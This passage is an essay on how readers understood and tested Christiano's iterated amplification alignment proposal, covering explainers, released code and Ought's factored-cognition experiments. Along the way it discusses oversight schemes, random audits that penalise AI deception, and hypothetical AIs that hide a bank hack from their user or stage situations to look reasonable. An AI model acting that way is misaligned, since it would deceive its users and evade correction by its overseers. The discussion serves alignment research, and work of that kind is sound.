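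The other is how to train for worst cases. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the model trains on those inputs. One obstacle, Christiano told AI Impacts, is that a model might misbehave only on inputs with a property that is easy to recognise but very hard to produce, so the adversary never constructs an example. One possible answer is to let the adversary describe such an input without producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, based on research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, develops this idea. The texts describe candidate methods but do not settle which to use.

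Researchers can also study this part separately. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing alignment into the problem of overseeing a system and the problem of avoiding rare catastrophic failures. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) addressed the second problem, using a language generation task and a tool that helped people find bad inputs. Shlegeris, who had co-written the 2018 paper, also worked on it. A tester who studies only how well people split questions is not testing whether a system avoids these failures.

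Even if each of these six choices had only two options, the scheme would have 64 versions. Christiano told AI Impacts that he doubted the final algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode he could write at the time. A tester can still check two things that every version needs. The helpers' answers must improve the human's answer, and training must capture that improvement without losing whatever made the team safe. A clear failure of either would be hard to blame on the choice of version.

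### What happened after 2020

Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team. By December 2021, when AXRP (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded. The method he turned to next was imitative generalization. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the main write-up of this method to January 2021. He thought HCH limited the new method in much the same way as the old one, and that the new method would also fail in some cases.

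Christiano's approach by then was to propose a training method, look for a conceivable situation in which it would lead to disaster, and revise the method to cope. ARC applied this to eliciting latent knowledge, its name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In August 2022, Evan Murphy was surprised to find that ARC's report on the problem contained a counterexample to both debate and iterated amplification. By this standard, one plausible story of failure is enough to require revising a proposal, whatever the experiments have shown. An outside tester who got iterated amplification working on current models would therefore not have answered Christiano's main worry about it.

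Later work at ARC tries to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms. Its guiding rule is never to assume that a model's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. Predicting behaviour on untested inputs is close to the problem that distillation left unsolved.

Other researchers have kept parts of the original idea. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which names iterated amplification among its predecessors, models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A player with a 400-point Elo advantage should win about ten games for every one they lose. The result bears only indirectly on iterated amplification, because in iterated amplification the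 overseer is a team that is supposed to be stronger than the model it trains.

The name is now also used for methods of making AI more capable. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published in 2025, describes IDA as bringing huge returns in AI self-improvement. It adds, in a passage quoted in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, that early versions have worked for many years on "easily verifiable tasks". On such tasks the method is closer to expert iteration, an earlier technique with a similar loop that relies on an outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification for tasks without such a measure, and success on verifiable tasks is not evidence that it works on those.

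## How informed readers misunderstood iterated amplification

People who use the name IDA loosely may never have read Christiano closely, but others read him for weeks or years, questioned him directly, and still got parts of the scheme wrong. Several of them published his corrections next to their own words, so anyone can check what each of them misunderstood and whether the mistake would have affected an experiment.

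### Eighteen corrections to one summary

Chi Nguyen spent about four weeks in the summer of 2019 writing *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. Nguyen had no background in machine learning or AI safety, but had help from several people who knew the field. A year later, Christiano reviewed the first third to half of the text. Nguyen left the errors in and published the original with Christiano's comments inserted word for word.

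Christiano made 18 comments. The table sorts them by what a reader would get wrong without them.

| What the comment affects | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How someone would build or judge a test | 7 | Nguyen wrote that the rounds of improvement might take anything from seconds to millennia. Christiano replied that they run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long as it does. |
| What the scheme promises about safety | 6 | Nguyen wrote that the scheme aims to prevent catastrophic mistakes. Christiano replied that it aims to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions. |
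| Wording, credit or emphasis | 5 | Nguyen called the loop self-improvement. Christiano thought this accurate but confusing, because AI safety researchers usually use the word differently. |

Sorting the comments takes some judgement, and someone else might classify two or three differently. But even a strict count would leave several that matter to a tester. Nguyen had presented the scheme as a safe version of self-play, in which an AI learns by playing against itself. Christiano saw no particular connection to self-play and wanted the scheme to compete with deep learning in general. A tester who relied on Nguyen's account might have chosen a two-player game for no good reason.

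Nguyen also described full success as producing the strongest AI anyone will ever build. Christiano's standard was an AI as good as any that developers could train directly with the same data, computing power and methods. A tester can therefore compare the result with a model trained directly with the same resources.

The most serious error for an experiment was about whose approval the AI needs. Nguyen wrote that the AI would take actions its user would approve of. Christiano replied that the approval has to come from the team of human and AI copies, since a human alone won't understand what the AI is doing. If a tester asked volunteers to rate a model's actions without help from AI copies, the experiment would leave out amplification.

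The corrections about safety narrow the scheme's promise and make it harder to check. Christiano was aiming for intent alignment, meaning that the AI tries to do what its user wants, however competent it is. Accidental damage does not count against that aim, so an experimenter who sees damage has to work out whether the AI meant to cause it.

This limit was already in print. More than a year before Nguyen started writing, William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* listed several things that Christiano did not claim, including that the system would never take a catastrophic action or that it would never misunderstand a command. Publishing the correction evidently didn't stop Nguyen, a careful reader, from making the same mistake.

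### When the author needs correcting

One of the 18 comments does not correct a misreading. It concerns corrigibility, by which Christiano roughly means that an AI keeps people informed and in control, and helps them correct it. Nguyen reported that Christiano thought a corrigible AI must also be intent aligned. Christiano commented that he didn't really think this was true, "though I may well have said it".

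In a comment on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano said his general intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. Nguyen reported this accurately and dated it to April 2018. Anyone who compared Nguyen's sentence only with Christiano's later comment would conclude that Nguyen had misunderstood, when in fact Christiano had changed his mind or expressed himself badly the first time.

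Another comment seems to contain a slip. Christiano wrote that if developers use a similar loop to maximise a reward, the result will not be limited in the same way, "but it will be safe". The "but" makes sense only if he meant that it won't be safe, which he also argues elsewhere. A reader who deferred to him without understanding the scheme well enough to notice the slip would learn the opposite of his view.

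It is also hard to tell what Christiano thought of the passages he didn't comment on. Nguyen warned that Christiano's review did not mean he endorsed any of the text, but later told a reader they could perhaps assume he accepted the passages he had read and not commented on. Christiano's last comment comes before the explanations of HCH, of how to protect the team from corrupting messages, and of how overseers might inspect a model. Those are the parts a tester would most need to get right, and nobody knows how many corrections he would have made there.

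Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, found the version with both the original claims and the corrections more useful than a clean text would have been, because it showed a misunderstanding he thought was probably common. The person who selected the post for the forum's front page agreed. Readers can easily take a correct statement as confirming what they already believed, and seeing the wrong version next to it helps.

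### A criticism of something Christiano did not propose

Yudkowsky knew far more about AI risk than Nguyen did and had discussed the scheme with Christiano at length more than once. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, written in March 2018, he admitted that he could not state Christiano's view as Christiano would. He was most interested in the idea of imitating humans exactly.

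He valued it as an answer to a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program the AI writes and reward the AI if the program solves cubes. But they can't easily check whether the program also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, so the reward doesn't protect against hidden extras. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its work would have only the properties of that person's own work.

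Yudkowsky argued that developers could not safely get a perfect imitation of a human, because imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI that could copy a human in every respect would probably be superintelligent, so developers would already need some other way to make a superintelligence safe.

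A looser copy would need a less powerful AI, but might lose the protection. Yudkowsky thought a copy exactly like Christiano except 5 IQ points duller would still be fairly safe. But if the copy were merely good enough that nobody could tell it from a human, it might have any property that people can't detect.

Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he didn't find it plausible and was not relying on it. He was relying on the two safeguards that the one-line formula omits: inspecting the model's reasoning and guarding against its worst cases. For the first, he suggested that a smarter overseer might use a second model, sharing part of the weaker model's network, to explain the weaker model's reasoning. He considered both safeguards hard problems, and both also depended on amplification working.

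Christiano fully accepted the argument that perfect imitation was too much to ask. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either the oversight or the reliability was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was "doomed".

Yudkowsky had misidentified what the scheme depended on, but his argument ruled out one way of making it safe and led Christiano to name two things it required. An outside tester can now look for evidence against either requirement. The two requirements are not a complete standard for a fair test, because an experiment can show that one method of oversight fails but not that every method must. The experiment that Christiano and colleagues published later that year tested neither requirement.

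A different misunderstanding came from talking to Christiano, who had told Yudkowsky about a plan to train a million AI predictors and expose any dishonest ones by comparing their answers. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times more expensive, and Christiano agreed that such an increase would make the plan unworkable. But Christiano had mentioned it only as one of three possibilities when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and he had since become pessimistic about it. People try out ideas in conversation that they may soon drop, and a listener who doesn't hear about the change can end up with a less accurate picture than someone who reads the latest post.

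Yudkowsky and Christiano also had some real disagreements. Yudkowsky doubted that people who each work for one day, starting with only basic arithmetic, could jointly invent an advanced training method that depends on calculus. Christiano thought they could and suggested testing it by experiment, but he first wanted to know which simpler tasks Yudkowsky expected them to fail at. In the comments, Christiano predicted good demonstrations within about one to two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared. Christiano said he thought they had not, and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

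### How a goal became a claim

Yudkowsky also objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. Christiano replied that he was not arguing from the parts to the whole. In his view, a system turns against its users because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing, and he aimed to combine weak agents without introducing such optimisation.

Shah's newsletter then summarised the reply as saying that there is no optimisation pressure for the system to be unaligned. A commenter who saw this summary accused Christiano of self-delusion for claiming to have removed the pressure. Christiano answered that he had only stated a goal. He offered to edit any wording that suggested otherwise, saying that he often writes sloppily.

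Shah was a well-informed reader trying to be fair, and his summary changed only a few words. But someone who used the summary to design an experiment would think Christiano had said the pressure was absent, and might take any sign of that pressure as a refutation. Christiano's original reply implies only that if the pressure appears, the method still needs work.

### A misreading that won a prize

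Dai had a different worry about dividing work into small pieces. People can often tell what someone really means by a request, and how far to go in carrying it out, but they can't explain how they know. They may also need to see the whole request to make these judgements. Dai argued that if each worker sees only a few words, the team will take requests too literally and lack the judgement to keep its user in control.

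During a long exchange in the comments, Dai concluded that the post had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility. In one example they discussed, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that the user would object. Dai had counted this as a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano considered it a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking so that the user could not correct it.

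Dai's misunderstanding was understandable, because Christiano's post on corrigibility had said that a corrigible AI helps people do things such as make better decisions and keep control of their resources. Those seem to require an AI that understands people about as well as a person does. Christiano explained that he had meant an AI that helps as well as it can, however capable it is. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to what he had published, and admitted that readers were aiming at a "moving target". He said his thinking had become much sharper since, though he still had no simple definition.

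Dai and Saunders both had trouble with Christiano's example of a well-meaning team that ends up pursuing its own estimate of the user's values. Dai assumed that the estimate would include the team's uncertainty, and so looked for a subtler fault in the example. Christiano had meant the obvious mistake of treating a guess as settled. He suggested that the team should ask what to do, given that this is its best guess. A team that asks this has a reason to check its guess with the user.

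In an experiment with volunteers, that question would be part of their instructions. A tester who misread the passage could train the volunteers to make the mistake Christiano was warning about, and then report that splitting up questions is unsafe. Dai guessed that the passage had confused more than 80% of readers. Christiano agreed that he had been sloppy, but said he could not have written it well because he didn't know exactly what the team should do. He suspected that he and Dai still misunderstood each other.

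Christiano still thought the criticism was valuable. That spring he had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, warning entrants that he had not explained his ideas clearly. He gave $5,000 for Dai's post and the surrounding discussion. He gave another $3,000 for a comment's point about how an attacker might take over a team without corrupting any single worker. Another reader thought the comment's other point rested partly on a misunderstanding. The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for explaining the difference between high- and low-bandwidth oversight, which Saunders had noticed partly because of Dai's comments.

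Readers also corrected one another. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong credited Dai with pointing out that Armstrong's earlier published critique of Christiano's scheme had overlooked the role of corrigibility, so Armstrong learned of the mistake without Christiano's help. But when Armstrong argued that the concept itself was still unclear, Christiano agreed that nobody had defined it precisely, so other readers could not have cleared this up.

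### Which methods count as amplification

Researchers can also disagree about whether a method is a version of the proposal. In 2018 a group at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants and then use them to help judge the work of the next AI. One member later wrote in a forum comment that the group had thought amplification was something quite different, namely training an AI to imitate the way an expert reasons, and had sorted out the terms after consulting Christiano.

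The author still could not see what amplification excluded, because it seemed to be a broad name for training AI with a human involved. Christiano replied that it covers any procedure that makes an agent more capable, combined with any procedure that trains a faster agent from the result. He added that a human was not essential. He thought recursive reward modelling fitted this description, but wrote that debate was not obviously an instance.

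Whether recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification affects which experiments count as tests of Christiano's scheme. If it is, a group that tests recursive reward modelling is also testing one version of the scheme, even if unknowingly, and a failure would be evidence about that version. But with a definition this broad, almost no single result could refute the scheme as a whole, since some other pair of procedures might have worked.

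A similar mistake is possible with HCH. One reader assumed that after a given number of rounds, the AI always matches a tree of humans with that many levels. Another pointed out that this depends on how the team works. If each member can ask only one copy one question, the result is a chain of people, not a branching tree. A tester who allowed each member only one question would be studying a much weaker system than the one usually called HCH.

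### How much to infer from these cases

Dai wrote that Christiano's writing on alignment was the "hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand" of anyone with whom Dai had held significant online discussions. This might suggest that outsiders cannot test iterated amplification without his help. The readers who misunderstood it were capable and could ask him questions, yet several of their errors would have changed an experiment. Someone with only the published texts might well do worse.

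But these cases cannot show how often careful readers go wrong. Someone who understood the scheme at once had little reason to write a long post about it. Saunders wrote because he had recently changed his mind, and the prize paid people to look for faults. Readers who were confused and gave up left no record either, so the rate of misunderstanding could be lower or higher than in the forum threads. To estimate it, someone would have to give the same texts to a group of researchers chosen in advance, ask each to describe an experiment, and check every description.

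The threads are also a poor place to look for tacit knowledge, because a written exchange would probably not reveal that a reader lacked a skill that can be learned only by working beside Christiano. He cleared up many of the readers' errors in a sentence or two, which suggests that he could have put the missing information in the original posts. He could not do this for corrigibility, because he had not finished working out what he meant.

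Yudkowsky and the DeepMind group both treated imitation as the foundation of the scheme. They were partly right, since Christiano had described imitation as one option. Two informed parties are unlikely to have made the same mistake through carelessness alone, so their agreement is better evidence about the texts than the number of errors is. A later tester could easily repeat the mistake by copying the 2018 experiment.

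## Explainers, FAQs and code as ways to pass on an author's understanding

Christiano answered many readers' questions about iterated amplification but could not answer everyone's. Other people wrote summaries and an FAQ, interviewed him, and repaired the code from the 2018 experiment so others could run it. An outside tester who never contacts Christiano will depend on these materials.

Readers did much of this explaining, partly because researchers in a hurry are reluctant to write. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who now runs ARC, says someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing."

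### What a summary leaves out

Zhu recommended Ajeya Cotra's guest post on Christiano's blog as an introduction to the scheme. Cotra describes a human who trains an AI to work as a personal assistant, then delegates separate tasks to many copies of it, such as finding a time for the weekly meeting, ordering lunch and balancing the budget. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen called Cotra's post easy to understand but limited in scope and short on detail.

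To keep the example simple, Cotra assumed that the first assistant does the job almost as well as a human. One reader took this to be a requirement of the scheme and argued that the first step would therefore need technology close to uploading, which means copying a person's mind into software. A trusted team of uploads could then by itself deal with the dangers of AI, so iterated amplification would arrive too late to be of much use.

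Other accounts start somewhere else:

| Account | The first AI | How later AIs learn |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues' experiment | Answers at random | By predicting the team's answers |
| Cotra's summary | A nearly human-level personal assistant | By imitation, or from frequent ratings |
| *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* | A limited system that answers questions using what it learned from Wikipedia | By imitation at first, then mainly from rewards |
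| *My understanding of how IDA works* | A system trained on a person's ratings of its actions, better than people at some things and worse at others | From ratings by a person with AI helpers |

These accounts are compatible, because Christiano's general scheme can start with any aligned system, or with an arbitrary one if the amplification step is designed to handle that. But testers who had read only one account would run different experiments depending on which one they had read.

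Summaries also tend to leave out formulas. Cotra lists several "narrow" training methods that should be relatively safe. One is to reward the AI for how reasonable each action seems to a human, instead of for its eventual consequences. A reader objected that the AI might create situations in which its actions look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat in order to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding each step by how much it improves the situation in the human's eyes. If V(s) is how good situation s seems, the reward for the first step is V(s₁) − V(s₀). But over n steps the rewards add up to

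(V(s₁) − V(s₀)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … + (V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)) = V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Everything in between cancels, so the AI is rewarded for how good the final situation looks, which the narrow method was meant to avoid. The person defending the suggestion thought this was fine over short periods. A tester would need to know how short, but Cotra's summary gives no figure.

The DeepMind researcher who had mistaken amplification for imitating an expert's reasoning thought Cotra's summary and the 2018 paper were the clearest accounts available, but he was still unsure how they fitted into Christiano's overall agenda.

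### Zhu's FAQ and its readers

Alex Zhu published his FAQ in the summer of 2018, after Christiano had asked him to correct earlier drafts. Yudkowsky commented that he didn't want to "invest huge amounts arguing with this" until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it. His caution was reasonable, since that spring he had published a long criticism that was partly about something Christiano had not proposed. Another commenter then pointed out that the FAQ now included a note that Christiano had no major disagreements with the text, though he might have put many small points differently.

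Yudkowsky had sketched where he thought the disagreement lay, and Christiano replied that one part seemed to respond to a misreading. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who could check whether each step of an AI's reasoning was safe would already know enough to build a safe AI directly. Christiano disagreed, because someone might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which ones work.

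The FAQ helped other readers more. One later wrote that it gave them their first understanding of the whole agenda instead of isolated pieces, and was a major reason they came to work on the agenda. A reader's feeling of understanding is weak evidence that they understand, but someone who goes on to work on a proposal has many chances to discover their mistakes.

A commenter who had followed the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano thought it was making some progress, mostly because Christiano kept vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations. The commenter expected this to be slow, because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones, and suggested that the two spend a weekend talking it through. Someone replied that a private conversation might be more efficient, but nobody else would learn from it.

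Some arithmetic supports the complaint. Six two-way design choices produce 64 possible versions of a proposal. A reader who guesses complete versions one at a time, and is told only whether each guess is right, will need about 32 attempts on average to find the right one, whereas a reader who asks about each choice separately needs six questions. An FAQ deals with each choice separately, which is a good reason to prefer it to a series of rebuttals, provided the author has made all six choices.

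### Why imitation alone is not the proposal

Zhu used the FAQ to correct what he called a common misconception, that the scheme takes one well-behaved assistant, runs it for longer, trains a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeats. He wrote that this description covers how the AI becomes more capable but omits the parts meant to keep it aligned.

Imitation loses small details. If each round kept 99% (an invented figure) of whatever makes the AI safe, about 37% would be left after 100 rounds. In Zhu's account, imitation mostly gets each new AI started. Most of the safety is supposed to come from adversarial training and from rewards that the team helps to set.

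The team trains the AI both to act and to explain its actions. Checking an explanation thoroughly takes a lot of work, so the team audits a few at random and penalises the AI heavily if it finds deception. Zhu compares this to tax inspections. Suppose an undetected deception earns the AI one extra unit of reward and the team audits one action in 100. The penalty must then be more than 99 units for deception to reduce the AI's average reward, or more than 199 if audits catch only half of the deceptions they examine. Zhu says that what matters is how often audits happen, how thorough they are and how bad it is to be caught, but gives no values for these.

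A tester who believed the misconception would leave out the audits and learn little about safety, whether the test succeeded or failed. Yet about three months after Zhu's correction, Christiano and colleagues published their experiment, which used imitation alone.

### What an endorsement covers

Christiano's endorsement rules out large errors in what Zhu wrote, but it doesn't show that the FAQ is complete or that Zhu understood everything in it. Zhu said in the FAQ that he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the AI's reasoning, and what that implied about the AI's abilities. He was also somewhat confused about how people who don't know calculus could jointly design a rocket. Because Zhu didn't have those details himself, a tester who needs them won't find them in the FAQ.

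The "many small points" may matter to an experiment. Zhu wrote that the agenda aims to build assistants that can "substantially assist" people. A commenter thought this understated the goal and cited an earlier post by Christiano, which the commenter read as aiming for aligned systems at least 90% as efficient as unaligned competitors. An experimenter could set a pass mark from the 90% figure but not from "substantially". Another commenter could not tell whether the finished AI should consult its overseer while in use, and if so, whether this is the main safeguard or a backup. An experimenter would have to build quite different systems depending on the answers.

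### What interviews add

An interviewer can ask what would change the author's mind, which is what a tester most needs to know. In 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that he might become more or less optimistic after learning how institutions solve similar problems, seeing whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, or watching how much progress researchers made over the following years.

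These show what Christiano's general optimism depended on, but none is the result of an experiment on iterated amplification. A tester would still have to ask what result would make him give up on this particular scheme. Interviews are also hard to use as a reference. Nguyen found that Christiano's podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, explained some of the intuitions but was not comprehensive, and that the spoken format was a drawback.

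### Code that its authors did not expect to run

A programmer has to settle definitions that a prose writer can leave vague. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano describes a chain of AIs, each trained with help from the one before. In one place he requires the team training the next AI to be at least as good as that AI, and in another he requires the next AI to be no better than the team. He presents these requirements as equivalent, but Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that they can differ. If the team is better at French and the next AI is better at sums, neither may be better overall. The next AI is then no better than the team, but the team isn't at least as good as the next AI. Someone writing a program would have to choose one requirement, and anybody could check the code to see which.

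Christiano and Shlegeris released the code for their 2018 experiment but warned readers not to expect it to run. They said they had written it to produce the paper's results, not to let other researchers reproduce them, and that they would not maintain it.

William Saunders and the programmer Richard Möhn got an implementation of IDA working, and *usable implementation of ida available* announced that people could run it "almost out of the box". Saunders had added a logic task and another type of model. Möhn added explanatory comments and made the program run on an ordinary computer. A tiny model could then learn an easy version of the shuffling task almost perfectly in about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 25 minutes.

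Christiano funded Möhn's project and advised him, so Möhn was not fully an outside tester. Möhn wanted to know what happens when the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. If mistakes multiply from round to round, the scheme needs another way to make answers reliable, such as combining several answers to the same question. He planned to add errors to the overseer's work and measure how often the trained AI failed.

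Möhn's first report contained one encouraging result. Unlike the AI in the original experiment, his learned to be more reliable than the team teaching it. Scattered errors are presumably harder to learn than the rule behind the correct answers, so the AI mostly learned the rule. But people worry most about consistent overseer errors, which an AI could learn as easily as anything else. Möhn himself thought that a tiny model on easy tasks gave few insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes and misunderstandings, which he was glad to have found before running anything expensive.

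Möhn also knew that the code covered only part of the proposal. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he planned to convert it from imitation to rewards, which would have brought it closer to what Christiano usually had in mind. But his first report was on the imitation version, and when he left the field in March 2020 he was still preparing to plan the paper. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that his results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to continue the funding, and that other funders had turned him down. He thought he knew too little about machine learning and research methods, and had built too few relationships with researchers, most of whom lived far away.

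This case also shows how released code can turn one reading of a proposal into the standard one. Starting from existing code takes much less work than writing a new version, so testers will tend to keep the choices its authors made for convenience. Here those included learning by imitation and using a hand-written program in place of the human. Raff avoided this by dropping any paper whose code he saw before his own version worked. His approach tests whether the paper contains the method, whereas running the authors' code tests only whether the code produces the results. It would help to do both for an alignment proposal, and it would be best to have two programs written by people who had not seen each other's work. Wherever the programs differ, the text probably leaves something unspecified.

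Readers also could not learn from the 2018 code how to split up a question that has no known procedure for answering it. Zhu's FAQ raises the problem of finding people "besides Paul" who can do this. Zhu hoped that Ought, a non-profit collecting data on how people break down tasks, would publish many examples. Ought later released a software library and tutorial for breaking down tasks with language models.

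### How explainers go out of date

Christiano changed what he meant by HCH, and many readers did not notice. As Zhu explains in the FAQ, most people used the name for a tree of people who can only pass questions down and answers up. By 2018 Christiano was using it for a stronger version, in which everyone can also talk directly to everyone else and write to a shared memory. Zhu thought tasks that require a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as the rocket, sounded difficult for the weaker version but possible for the stronger one, where people could use the shared memory to build up knowledge that no individual has. If volunteers fail at such a task without shared notes, their failure is evidence against the weaker version only.

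Authors can also update a text without making the change easy to see. Christiano reposted *Capability amplification* in January 2019, more than two years after he wrote it. A note in an appendix names a different method as his "current best proposal", but a reader who stopped at the conclusion would miss it.

Later writers also update explanations to reflect new technology. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates amplification with medical research. A language model finds relevant studies, another summarises them, and a team of experts reviews the summaries. This is easier to picture than a tree of identical humans, but it illustrates only the amplification step, so a tester who built exactly this would have a capable team but no AI learning from it.

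Even readers who follow every change can lose track. Wei Dai, after years of discussing the scheme with Christiano, compiled a *list of resolved confusions about ida* in 2019, partly as a reminder to himself, because he had been falling back into confusions that earlier discussions had cleared up. After one explanation, he strongly suspected that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but he couldn't remember when. His list links each item to the original discussion so that readers can judge whether the confusion was resolved. Any explainer would be more useful with a dated endorsement, since Christiano's approval of a text in 2018 doesn't cover what he came to think later.

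### Predicting the author's answer

A reader can restate a proposal well and still not know how to apply it. A harder test is to have the reader predict how the author would answer new design questions. Someone other than the author could write 20 such questions, such as whether the workers may share notes or whether the finished AI consults its overseer. Each would have two possible answers. The author would answer in private, with the option of replying "undecided", and readers would commit to their predictions before seeing the answers.

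If the author had settled on an answer to all 20 questions, a reader who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Giving some readers only the papers and others the FAQ or the code as well would show how much the FAQ and the code each add. The author should also answer the same questions again a few months later. If the two sets of answers match on only 16 questions, no reader can fairly be expected to do much better. A high score would show that a reader could design the experiment the author had in mind, but not whether the author's ideas are correct.

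Nobody seems to have tried this in full with iterated amplification, but people have made informal attempts at predicting one another. In the comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky wrote out how "the imaginary Paul in my head" would reply to one of his objections. Christiano scripted a short conversation in which Yudkowsky answers one of Christiano's hopes with "I doubt it". During a later debate about how suddenly AI will progress, one participant admitted to having expected different arguments from Yudkowsky. Another researcher privately listed their disagreements with an essay by Yudkowsky, then compared the list with one that Christiano published and found some of the same points. The researcher correctly committed to a list before making the comparison, but it recorded their own opinions rather than predictions of Christiano's.

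After reading the earlier posts in Christiano's series, one reader of *Capability amplification* expected him to consider amplification a fairly tractable problem and an excellent one to work on. Christiano instead concluded that it seemed less tractable than his other problems and was unlikely to suit machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. The reader was "very surprised" and asked for an explanation. But that conclusion dated from 2016, and by the time Christiano reposted it, he had published a machine-learning paper on amplification himself. The reader's unintended prediction may therefore have matched his views in 2019 quite well.

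## Experiments on splitting up problems, and the dispute over what they tested

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided among workers who each see only a small piece of the problem. Iterated amplification depends on it. Anyone can test the hypothesis by recruiting volunteers, without having to predict Christiano's answers. Ought began testing it on people in 2018.

### Ten minutes each

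In Ought's relay trial, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write some code. Someone who had seen none of this work then took over for ten minutes, and so on until a player found the right answer. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers started 40 problems between September and November 2018, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

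This is less clearly a failure than it sounds, because the players were spread thinly. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each. Fifteen of the problems had at most five players, so those chains ended before using as much time as a single person might need. Ought also counted one problem as unsolved because the answer was wrong by a hundred-millionth. The longest chain is harder to excuse, because none of its 41 players found and fixed a single faulty line of code.

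One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading a few of them took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that required no understanding of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition needs jobs like that, and the score of four out of 40 doesn't show how often players created them.

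Ought drew modest conclusions. In its report that December, Ought (2018) described its experiments as exploratory and not intended to give substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It added that some players could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so it was hard to attribute their failures to splitting up the problems. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working normally, and they wrote "probably" because they had not made a rigorous comparison. When a reader asked about the larger scientific question, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude, because the problems, the teams or the software might have been at fault.

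### How close Ought was to Christiano

Ought had close ties to the work on amplification. The idea for the relay came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. Some of the players worked at OpenAI, as Christiano did at the time. Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, confirmed that its early small-scale experiments used people who already knew what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. Christiano gave Ought money and was still on its board when AXRP interviewed him in December 2021.

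In July 2019 he wrote that experiments like those Ought was then running were a major part of his best guess about how to align AI, and that the final scheme could literally involve training AI systems to replace the human participants. He expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially or reject it.

These connections would make it hard to dismiss Ought's trials as the work of people who had misread the proposal. The later dispute was about what the results meant, and nobody in it seriously alleged a misreading.

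### From solving problems to judging arguments

The relay let players organise the work however they liked. Ought's other trials in 2018 were closer to HCH, the tree of people passing questions to one another. Participants used a program called Mosaic to split a question into subquestions, which other people answered without necessarily seeing the original. Groups of seven to ten people did this for seven one-hour sessions, mostly working on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

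Ought's participants solved only a few of the questions. Ought estimated that a question which takes one person five to ten minutes would take a group at least one or two hours to solve by splitting it up. It thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In most sessions each person had 90 seconds per piece, and Ought came to think that the rush made the task harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about instead limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Such a limit was also closer to Christiano's reason for using small pieces, since he wanted them for security, which doesn't require anyone to hurry.

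In 2019 Ought changed the task so that participants judged arguments prepared by experts instead of solving problems themselves. Ought (2020) describes a trial with film reviews. An expert read a review and made a true or false claim about it, then built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Judges who never saw the review each rated individual steps. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

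With trees of two levels, the method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time. But the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each kind of tree, to get the best results. They also report another setting, under which accuracy for the two-level trees was 59% and four in ten accepted claims were false. Ought's employees wrote the claims, knowing what the experiment was for.

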